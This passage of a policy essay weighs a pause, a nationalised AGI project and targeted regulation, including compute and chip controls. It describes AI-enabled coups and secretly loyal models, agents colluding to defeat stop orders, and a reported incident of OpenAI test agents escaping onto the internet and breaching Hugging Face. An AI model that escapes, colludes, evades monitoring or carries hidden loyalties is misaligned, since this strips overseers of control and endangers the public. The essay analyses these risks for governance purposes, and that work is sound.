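Both reasons support a pause as much as they support a race. A pause also fails if someone can steal the latest model and continue developing it, or if one company can profit by breaking the agreement. Barnett and Scher point out that export controls and better protection of weights and research secrets would help with either strategy. A government that had merged its developers would also have fewer of them to stop, and a national project could even switch to designing the technology for enforcing a halt. A reader could accept everything Aschenbrenner writes about spies and competition and still prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

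*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults him for giving too little thought to a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. The disagreement depends largely on whether China would accept a pause and whether each side could tell if the other was cheating. If not, an American pause would eventually use up the American lead.

For anyone who wants to halt AI development, the main reason to put it under state command is that the state would have the authority to stop it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to take control of AI development to prevent superintelligence. Governments would require companies to account for their compute, set hard caps on the compute used to train or run a model, and impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies could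 still build powerful tools that lack this combination. Most of this could be done through targeted regulation.

Barnett and Scher think a short pause could begin inside the United States, where most frontier development takes place. A long pause would have to be global and might last decades or even centuries. Narrow AI for medicine or biology could continue. They acknowledge that a halt becomes harder to enforce as developers learn to do more with less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year, after ten years inspectors would have to look for training runs about a thousandth of the original size. These efficiency gains might slow once few people were allowed to work on them, but a rule that at first covers a dozen companies could eventually cover a great many computer owners. Whoever enforced it would have a good deal of power over everyone else, and Barnett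 and Scher themselves say central control of compute carries a major risk of authoritarianism.

One argument for state command is military advantage. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the present American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks that a lead of months could decide a war. He proposes that the United States and its allies use that lead to keep superintelligence from hostile states and terrorists, while offering other countries a share of its peaceful benefits.

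This plan can fail in at least seven ways, according to Barnett and Scher:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Dangerous capabilities reach terrorists or rogue states.
- The race causes sabotage or war.
- Progress stalls for lack of chips or ideas.
- The project loses control of its own AI.
- Superintelligence fails to give a decisive advantage, for example because it cannot prevent nuclear retaliation.
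- Politics defeats the project, either because somebody uses the AI to seize power or because leaders fear such abuse too much to use it at all.

Any one of these failures is enough to defeat the project's aims, so an advocate of racing has to be confident that the project would avoid every one. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, and the failures were independent, its chance of avoiding all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The 90% is only an illustration, and the failures are not equally bad, since a stalled project would waste money while a war could kill millions.

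### What a national project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, and asks what would make such a project less dangerous. The study draws on interviews with safety and governance experts and proposes seven features:

1. Channels that carry warnings quickly from technical staff to project leaders and the president.
2. Rules for pausing.
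3. A board with binding authority.
4. Separate teams for internal audit and for estimating risk.
5. A geopolitics division with plans for crises, including theft of the weights and an attempted power grab inside the project.
6. A programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements.
7. Limits on how far AI may take over the research.

The rules for pausing are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once by telling a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the pause might have an hour to justify it. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a stop. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the staff's power to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line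 can pull to stop it.

The project would also have to stop at set points, such as before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access. At each point the developers would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anybody can write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before training them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Following these rules might therefore make the project too slow to win the race that was used to justify it.

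Congress would create the board by statute and fill it with civilian technical experts. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its five members need Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only advise, while the AGI board could forbid a training run. The AGI board would have authority over technical safety but not over how the government used the finished AI. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the danger of concentrated power for others to study, so the seven features protect much better against an accident than against a president who intends to misuse the project.

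### The arguments of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra the same day, and that the company's president thought the model might qualify as AGI. Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders' office argued that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

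In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose a ban on superintelligence. They define this as any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A new cabinet-level department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also monitor frontier models and oversee the removal of dangerous traits, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Advanced AI development would pause until the department had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and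 companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

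The bill's weakness is its definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. Matching human performance across many tasks is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence, and current models already match it in many fields. A department applying such a broad definition could end up choosing which existing products to destroy. A narrower definition, tied to published tests that a company could contest in court, would make the ban strict but targeted.

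Sanders and Casar would stop the most dangerous work without taking over the companies, but the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take them over as well. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a handful of untrustworthy oligarchs control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. He attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators could block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He says this would permit AI to kill up to 50 people. That criticism is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. His stronger point is that the public cannot see inside the companies and has to guess whether their warnings of extinction are sincere or a way of selling shares.

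Many readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he answers that the owners should get nothing, whereas the French state paid owners heavily in the nationalisations of the 1980s. He treats the question as one of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act. That law gives the president power over contracts and supplies, not ownership, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state. Nationalisation would not obviously loosen that connection, since the same government runs the security agencies.

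Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, where the state owns the companies, and "soft" nationalisation, where it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He counts Sanders's separate proposal for the government to own half of each large AI company as an example of nationalisation. Thierer argues that officials would choose which companies succeed, and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. The economist Alfred Kahn, who led the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured their regulator so thoroughly that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. Thierer also fears for free speech, because officials with a stake in a company could influence its models' answers.

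Thierer's best evidence is that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This is a clear example of function creep, and it took only a partial stake. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His case is less convincing on catastrophic risk. He praises a system in which entrepreneurs are free to fail and try again, which works well when others can recover from the failure, but he offers no specific remedy for stolen model weights or loss of control.

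### One project, few checks

The main objection to state command concerns the power it would give to whoever ran the project. It goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power at present needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers. Some of them can refuse, resign or talk to the press.
2. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and it might obey whoever controlled it.
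3. A single project would leave no domestic rival with comparable AI that could expose the abuse or resist it.
4. Secrecy would keep out journalists, independent researchers and most legislators. Vetting and limits on leaving would make it harder for the remaining staff to object.
5. A president, a project director or a small group of insiders could therefore gain lasting control with very few accomplices.

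*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, identifies three things that would make a coup easier. Leaders might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Insiders might train secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. A national project would make exclusive access much more likely. It would also remove rival developers, leaving fewer people able to discover a secret loyalty.

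In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar also considered whether Western AGI projects should merge. They were uncertain how a merger would affect racing and security. It would end competition between Western companies but might speed up competition with China. There would be fewer sites to protect, but spies would have a stronger reason to attack them. Davidson and Hadshar were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and tentatively concluded that centralisation would do more harm than good.

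Aschenbrenner replies that private development has the same problem in a worse form. He thinks it plausible that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. The company's employees could not prevent this, since AI would by then have replaced most of them. The armed forces already have the means to seize power, but elections, courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain them. Nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons to balance the government's. He writes that the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories, unlike these restraints on the armed forces, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

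The comparison with company executives is fair, and it shows that leaving AI to the market does not guarantee dispersed power. But if AI can replace employees who might resist a chief executive, it can also replace officers who might refuse a president's orders. This would weaken Aschenbrenner's restraints, which depend partly on such people. A company is also subject to a government with police and courts, as long as that government remains the stronger of the two, whereas a national project would put the AI and the police under the same command.

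In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of liberty as a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong for its society and one that is too weak. AGI could give officials so much power to watch and control people that the state became despotic, or give private groups so much power that the state lost its authority. On this view, the best arrangement depends partly on how far ahead one company gets. While several developers remain close together, merging them would remove a working check. The case for public control would be much stronger if one of them were about to become more powerful than the government.

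### Proposed safeguards

*Situational Awareness* suggests a few ways to keep a national project accountable. Congress would fund it, and the Senate might confirm its senior officials. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden even from the vice-president. Allied democracies would take part and provide a further check, as Britain did under its wartime nuclear pact with the United States. Belfield develops this idea into a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, and expects it to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by the big technology companies. Allies could object to an abuse or withdraw their staff, though an American president could still order troops to take over a data centre on American soil.

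Forethought's researchers focus more on the AI systems themselves. They want developers and governments to set rules against helping with a coup, to train models to follow those rules even when a head of state orders otherwise, and to have independent experts check models for secret loyalties. They also want several bodies, including legislatures and courts, to have access to advanced AI, so that the executive is not the only branch using it. Most of these measures would work with either private companies or a national project, but they depend on verifying what a model will do, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

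Formal authority over the project may not be enough either. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows, in a small model worked out by hand with no experiment, that AI agents with separately approved permissions can together defeat a lawful civilian order to stop a system. A legislature that wanted to be able to stop an AI reliably would therefore need a way to enforce its order that did not depend on that AI.

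Thierer would rely on keeping many competing developers, which protects against a coup by any one of them but makes a coordinated stop harder. Safeguards for a national project would be easier to secure before a merger, while companies still owned the models and could bargain. Congress could then insist on an independent board, access for the courts and a role for allies. After the merger, it would be asking the people who controlled the country's most powerful AI to give up some of that control.

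## The argument for targeted regulation

Merging a country's AI developers would give officials enormous power before anyone knew how much of it they needed. Supporters of targeted regulation would start from the particular ways in which AI could cause a disaster, and give officials only the powers that each of them calls for. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A few companies train frontier models, and a fairly small number of suppliers sell the other things an attacker would need, such as synthetic DNA.
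2. Rules for these companies and suppliers can therefore remove much of the danger while leaving everyone else alone.
3. Any one barrier may fail, so several separate barriers are safer.
4. Officials will sometimes make mistakes or abuse their powers. They can do less harm with a power that a statute confines to one purpose, and the people they wrong can go to court.

### Three versions of the case

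*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument against concentrating control. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to stay in charge of it. If so, the main dangers would come from people using AI for their own ends, and the best policy would be resilience. They contrast resilience with non-proliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models.

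Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. Criminals would ignore a licensing rule, and governments would need ever harsher measures to keep a capability scarce. Non-proliferation would be risky even if it succeeded, because if most software relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose all of it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows.

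They also doubt that a developer can build a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from someone who wants to steal passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people from phishing emails no matter who or what wrote them.

Part of their objection is that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think the forecasts behind AI licensing are such beliefs. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that a measure needs stronger justification if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency declarations and executive orders. By this standard, even a licensing statute with full court review needs a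 strong justification, because it does the first two.

Much of the case for targeted regulation depends on whether AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control speculative, partly because organisations would try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. An incident in July 2026 challenges this argument because the harm came from a test. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, in an internal test with reduced safeguards, found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion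 without knowing where it came from, as a resilient organisation should.

Anthropic puts more weight on models. In *The case for targeted regulation* (2024), the company urged governments to act within eighteen months. It wanted developers to publish their safety policies and test results, with some way to check them, and to have incentives to make those policies effective. It also wanted the rules to be simple and no broader than the risk requires. Its prototype was its own safety policy, which has an "if-then" structure: if a model reaches a defined level of capability, the developer must apply stronger safeguards, while less capable models are not delayed further. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has an interest in laws that resemble what it already does.

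Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, relies more on invention in *d/acc*. He wants to speed up defensive technologies that work without a trusted central authority, such as cheap air testers, open-source vaccines and secure software. He rejects Bostrom's freedom tag because the central authority may itself be the source of the danger. His example is Covid, which he thinks government-funded research may have caused.

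Critics told Buterin that these defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. He responded by endorsing liability law and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own military. Officials would have little room to favour anyone, but the three bodies could together stop most of the world's AI, which is surprisingly centralised for a programme about dispersing power.

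The three versions of the argument conflict in places. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open-weight releases, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Anthropic would judge open and closed models alike by their measured risk. Buterin's pause button is non-proliferation on a very large scale. Most of the disagreement seems to come from different estimates of how likely loss of control is.

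### The instruments

Disclosure is the least restrictive form of targeted regulation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require it of companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ operations in training and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model, and a risk assessment every six months. The reports would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Outsiders could then compare a company's conduct with its promises, but a company could comply even if the safeguards it described were weak.

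In Anthropic's proposal for independent audits, a developer would give an outside evaluator its unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and the evaluator would publish a review covering the same four risks. Developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A more basic problem is that the science is immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist.

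Incident reporting requires developers to tell the government about serious incidents, such as somebody stealing a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. It covers both misuse and loss of control, and helps other companies avoid the same failure. Anthropic proposes a deadline of 15 days, which seems long when AI agents can attack another company without the victim knowing whose they are.

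Pre-release approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the process US regulators use to certify aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a large compute threshold, and would have to supply the model's details, its expected capabilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would design an experiment to test each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would set the conditions under which the developer could release the model. Security and safety duties would continue after release, so the scheme addresses misuse, loss of control and theft by foreign rivals.

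Salvador admires the safety record of US commercial aviation, which as of 2024 had seen two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. Aircraft engineers know fairly well what a safe wing must withstand, but Salvador acknowledges that AI regulators still need a complete list of requirements for a safe model and reliable experiments to test for them. Salvador also acknowledges that a developer could evade the scheme by using an unapproved model internally.

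Customer checks would require cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone renting a lot of compute. They are meant to stop criminals, and foreign rivals who might rent chips that export controls prevent them from buying. The repealed 2023 executive order on AI included such checks, as LawAI recounts. The checks would not affect people who own their machines.

Screening DNA orders is meant to prevent biological misuse. Companies that make synthetic DNA would compare each requested sequence with known or predicted hazards, and verify any customer who requested a worrying one. Anthropic proposes making this screening compulsory and extending it to manufacturers of benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

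Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause. Buterin would hold users liable first, because they decide what the AI does, and then deployers and developers, because they are more likely to have the money. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment in the course of a catastrophe. This would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security, though it seems harsh on an owner who took reasonable care. An advantage of liability is that lawmakers do not have to predict how the technology will develop. However, no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and Buterin thinks the most likely culprits in a superintelligence disaster are militaries, which are mostly beyond the reach of lawsuits.

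Court-ordered stops apply to models already in use, whether the danger is misuse or loss of control. In one of Anthropic's designs, the agency would have to sue, and could do so only over listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first and seek court approval afterwards.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping AI in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume. Legal authority may also be insufficient, because a court order has little effect on copies of an agent running on machines that nobody has located. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the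 system. In cases involving AI agents where a stop had been possible in principle, it was mostly the technical means that were missing.

### Rules for models, companies and uses

A rule can apply to an AI model, the company that makes it, or a particular use of it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) favours rules on uses. The same model might assess job applicants, write children's stories and check computer code. These uses raise quite different concerns and share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as size and compute, so Wang and colleagues expect rules on the model to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They want regulators to examine everything that contributes to a harm in a particular use, including factors other than AI.

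Anthropic replies that a chatbot is a fully general product whose uses nobody can list in advance. The underlying model is also the easiest thing to track, because training one takes a lot of money and many scarce chips.

Each side is right about different harms. Regulating how AI is used can work when a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan, because regulators know who the bank is and already have laws on lending. It does not work for terrorists, who will not ask for permission, or for an AI system that escapes its developer, which has no authorised use to regulate. For these dangers, rules have to apply to the model, its developer, or the materials an attacker needs.

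Rules on companies have the advantage of covering models that a developer keeps for its own use. Anthropic's thresholds depend on both a model's training compute and the company's revenue or spending. They would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that small specialised systems can already have serious military effects.

### A small group tries to make a pathogen

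Suppose that half a dozen people want to start a pandemic, and hope that AI will make up for their lack of expertise. Targeted rules could stop them at six points:

1. **The model.** The law makes developers test whether their models help with biological weapons, add safeguards and protect the weights. The group might get around the safeguards, or use an open-weight model.
2. **The account.** A developer might notice alarming requests and close the group's account, and a cloud provider would check who was renting enough compute to retrain a model. Neither can see a model on the group's own computers.
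3. **The DNA order.** A supplier screens the sequence and asks who the customer is. The group might find a supplier in a country without screening, or order something that the software fails to recognise.
4. **The laboratory.** Safety rules cover private as well as public laboratories, and staff need vetting before they handle the most dangerous pathogens. The group also needs specialised equipment and practical skill, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a real obstacle even for people with good information.
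5. **The police.** A rejected order or a closed account gives investigators a named suspect, and they can ask a judge for a warrant.
6. **The outbreak.** Monitoring systems that can detect unfamiliar pathogens give early warning. Respirators, cleaner indoor air and fast vaccine production then slow the spread.

If each of the six barriers independently stopped half of the attempts that reached it, only one attempt in 64 (0.5⁶) would succeed. A group running an open-weight model at home would avoid the first two barriers, raising its chance to one in 16. The 50% figure is invented, and the barriers are unlikely to be independent, since people clever enough to deceive a DNA supplier may also be good at avoiding the police. Still, the example shows why supporters prefer many modest barriers. Losing two of them makes success four times as likely, whereas a country that relied entirely on keeping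 models secret would have no protection left after a leak.

A central authority could instead ban open-weight models, put every large data centre under security-agency supervision, and search the whole population's messages, purchases and laboratory records. It could also raid a building or close every DNA supplier within hours. Its main advantage is that it could connect a question to a chatbot, an equipment purchase and a rented laboratory, which may each look innocent and which no single company sees together.

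Targeted rules can provide some of that ability. Anthropic proposes legal protection for AI and biotechnology companies that share intelligence about threats with each other and the government. A statute could also make suppliers report rejected orders, so that a customer could not just try the next company. The central authority would still be more likely to find a group that triggered none of these checks, but it would have to search among hundreds of millions of innocent people, which would produce many false alarms. It would also need DNA screening and preparations for an outbreak, because it could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

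### What the US Constitution allows

American lawmakers who want to license AI models or keep AI research secret must take account of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. It relies on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court treated the program as speech. The appeals court distinguished it from object code, which instructs a machine and communicates nothing to people. Engineers write and discuss training algorithms, but they don't discuss a model's billions of weights individually. The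 case is not binding precedent, and an opponent could argue that a language model's function is to produce expression, so a court cannot separate that function from expression.

Even if weights counted as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system that gave developers enough procedural protection. Classifying research would be much harder to defend because it would suppress the ideas themselves. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might well be unable to show this for a paper on cheaper training methods, since any harm would depend on what other people later did with those methods. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government classify nuclear research, but courts have rarely tested such powers, partly because a trial can expose the secrets the government wants to protect. The difficulty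 of classifying research is also a problem for licensing, because published research could help developers stay below a compute threshold.

Administrative law further limits licensing. Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require the industry to be licensed, and the agency's rulemaking might then be too slow for AI. The statute should also specify when a developer becomes entitled to approval, so that the developer knows when it can demand a fair procedure. Mark and Scher regard both licensing and classification as sound policies, so their view that licensing would survive in court may be somewhat optimistic.

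### Delay, capture, gaps and foreign rivals

Legislatures often act only after a disaster. Salvador describes how an American company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 that contained a poison used in antifreeze. It killed over 100 people, and Congress then required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. Waiting for a disaster would be a terrible way to regulate engineered pathogens. Rules also become outdated. Buterin criticises SB 1047, a failed California bill, for setting its threshold at $100 million in training costs, because the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for about $6 million.

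If-then rules and annual reviews of the thresholds would help with outdated rules, but not with a legislature that does nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that legislative inaction is a severe problem for resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can pressure AI companies without any of these. They warn that governments which neglect resilience will resort to extraordinary powers. Their programme faces a serious difficulty because it depends on the kind of government they say the United States lacks.

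Regulated companies may also capture their regulators. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made this charge when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's 2026 proposal partly answers the charge, because it would impose duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals but not on small companies. Gupta and Reddie describe a less obvious kind of capture. If regulators can learn about AI only through systems that a few firms own, those firms influence which risks officials take seriously and what oversight seems feasible. Narayanan and Kapoor favour several competing regulators, which would be harder to capture than one. A captured agency that can only inspect safety reports also does less damage than a captured authority with power over every data centre.

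For some threats, even one failure is too many. With the invented figures from the pathogen example, the chance of at least one success would be about 15% over ten attempts and 79% over a hundred. Better barriers would lower these chances, but never to zero. A central authority has gaps too, so the comparison depends on the size of those gaps and the authority's other drawbacks. Targeted regulation looks least adequate against loss of control. Mark and Scher doubt that resilience is possible against a system more intelligent than people, and Anthropic admits that plans for resilience to loss of control are less mature than those for biological and cyber attacks.

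*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against dropping safety rules to stay ahead of China, even if other countries decline to adopt the same rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gave up safety for speed would gain only a brief lead. It would also expose its own people to the risks of its models, including easier access to biological weapons.

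That is a good reply to the case for deregulation, but it also limits what domestic rules on developers can do. If American law keeps a dangerous capability off the market, a foreign open-weight model may have it within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would use those months to strengthen defences. Secure hospital software and domestic DNA screening work against attackers at home, wherever their model came from. Neither would stop a group abroad that bought its DNA from an unscreened supplier. Once a pandemic had started there, other countries would have to rely on early detection, protective equipment and vaccines.

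## Engineering studies of controlling chips, data centres and networks

Buterin's pause button, Barnett and Scher's worldwide halt and most plans for a national project assume that officials can find AI chips, learn what the chips are doing and switch them off. Researchers have started to check how much of this is possible today.

Chips look like the best place to intervene because each one is a physical object in one place, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules on them could leave phones, cars and most computers alone. The supply chain is also narrow, depending on NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Large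 clusters are hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and conspicuous cooling equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide chip control into three tasks: preventing forbidden work on chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most of the attention goes to the first task. They expect that finding undeclared chips will become impossible before the other two tasks do.

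A count by Epoch AI suggests how hard it would be to locate frontier AI chips. Of 20.2 million worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI could match only 15% of the chips to a particular building, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government that could demand sales records would do better.

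### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose also registering data centres, chip factories and their machines, with random visits to check the recorded locations. Officials could begin with a census based on chipmakers' records. Aarne and Petrie expect it to cover nearly all data-centre chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of them. However, they doubt that anyone could prove that no government has a secret data centre.

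The inspectors would have to look for tampering as well as for missing chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on about one in every thousand new devices. If a saboteur has altered *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 altered devices, about 10% for 100 and 0.1% for one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a secret cluster, which needs many chips. It is a poor defence against somebody who wants to steal a model, since by Aarne and Petrie's own account one compromised device may be enough.

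Random visits are slow, so several researchers want chips to report their own location. In one design, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within about 1,000 km of the server. Repeating the test from several servers can narrow down the region.

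Indirect routes and congestion slow the replies, which makes the estimate less precise. A regulator could treat any chip as being in a forbidden location unless the check rules that out, but this would penalise honest owners near a border. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that the checks need a network connection, while the most cautious way to protect a valuable model is to keep its data centre off the internet.

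### Controls inside the chip

Location checks are one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function built into chips or related equipment that reports or limits how people use the chips. O'Gara's team describes three others.

The first is a signed usage report. A meter on the chip counts its work, and a secure module signs the total so a regulator can tell the figure came from that chip. This would let officials check a developer's claim to have stayed below a compute threshold. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures so far.

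Another mechanism limits how many chips can work together. Training a frontier model requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, so a manufacturer could seal chips into small groups, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to chips outside it. Small jobs would run normally. The limit becomes less useful as developers get better at training across separate sites.

The last mechanism, offline licensing, requires each chip to have a digital licence that covers a fixed amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another. Intel already sells a commercial version that unlocks extra functions on some of its processors. A government version would let whoever issued the licences slow or stop any chip by refusing to renew its licence.

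Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would combine these functions. A second processor, in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, would check all the data going in and out. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to use it:

- **Verification.** The owner can prove that a training run followed the rules without revealing the model. The owner can also refuse, and then face whatever penalty the law or treaty provides.
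- **A common ruleset.** Every chip refuses to run computations that break rules agreed in advance, and all the major states have to sign any change.
- **Discretionary enforcement.** An authority can restrict or disable a particular owner's chips more or less as it likes.

The same hardware could therefore support either targeted regulation or centralised control, depending on who holds the keys. The common ruleset may be the hardest arrangement to build, though it sounds the fairest. The chip would have to identify dangerous computations from technical information alone, and misuse often depends on what somebody does with the result. A protein-design program does much the same calculations for a vaccine researcher as for a terrorist.

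### What exists now

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of each measure a halt might need. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that no working prototype exists. Ansari uses a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The main ratings are as follows.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
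| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Inspecting known data centres | High (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the level of the data centre | High (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Using cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now (Ansari) |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Near-term (Ansari) |
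| Moving AI chips into a few declared data centres | Medium (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Chips that report their own location | Low (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Meters on the chip that count its operations | Needs research and development (Ansari) |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low (Barnett and colleagues) |

A "high" rating means that a government could start implementing the measure with existing technology, whether or not any government already has it in place.

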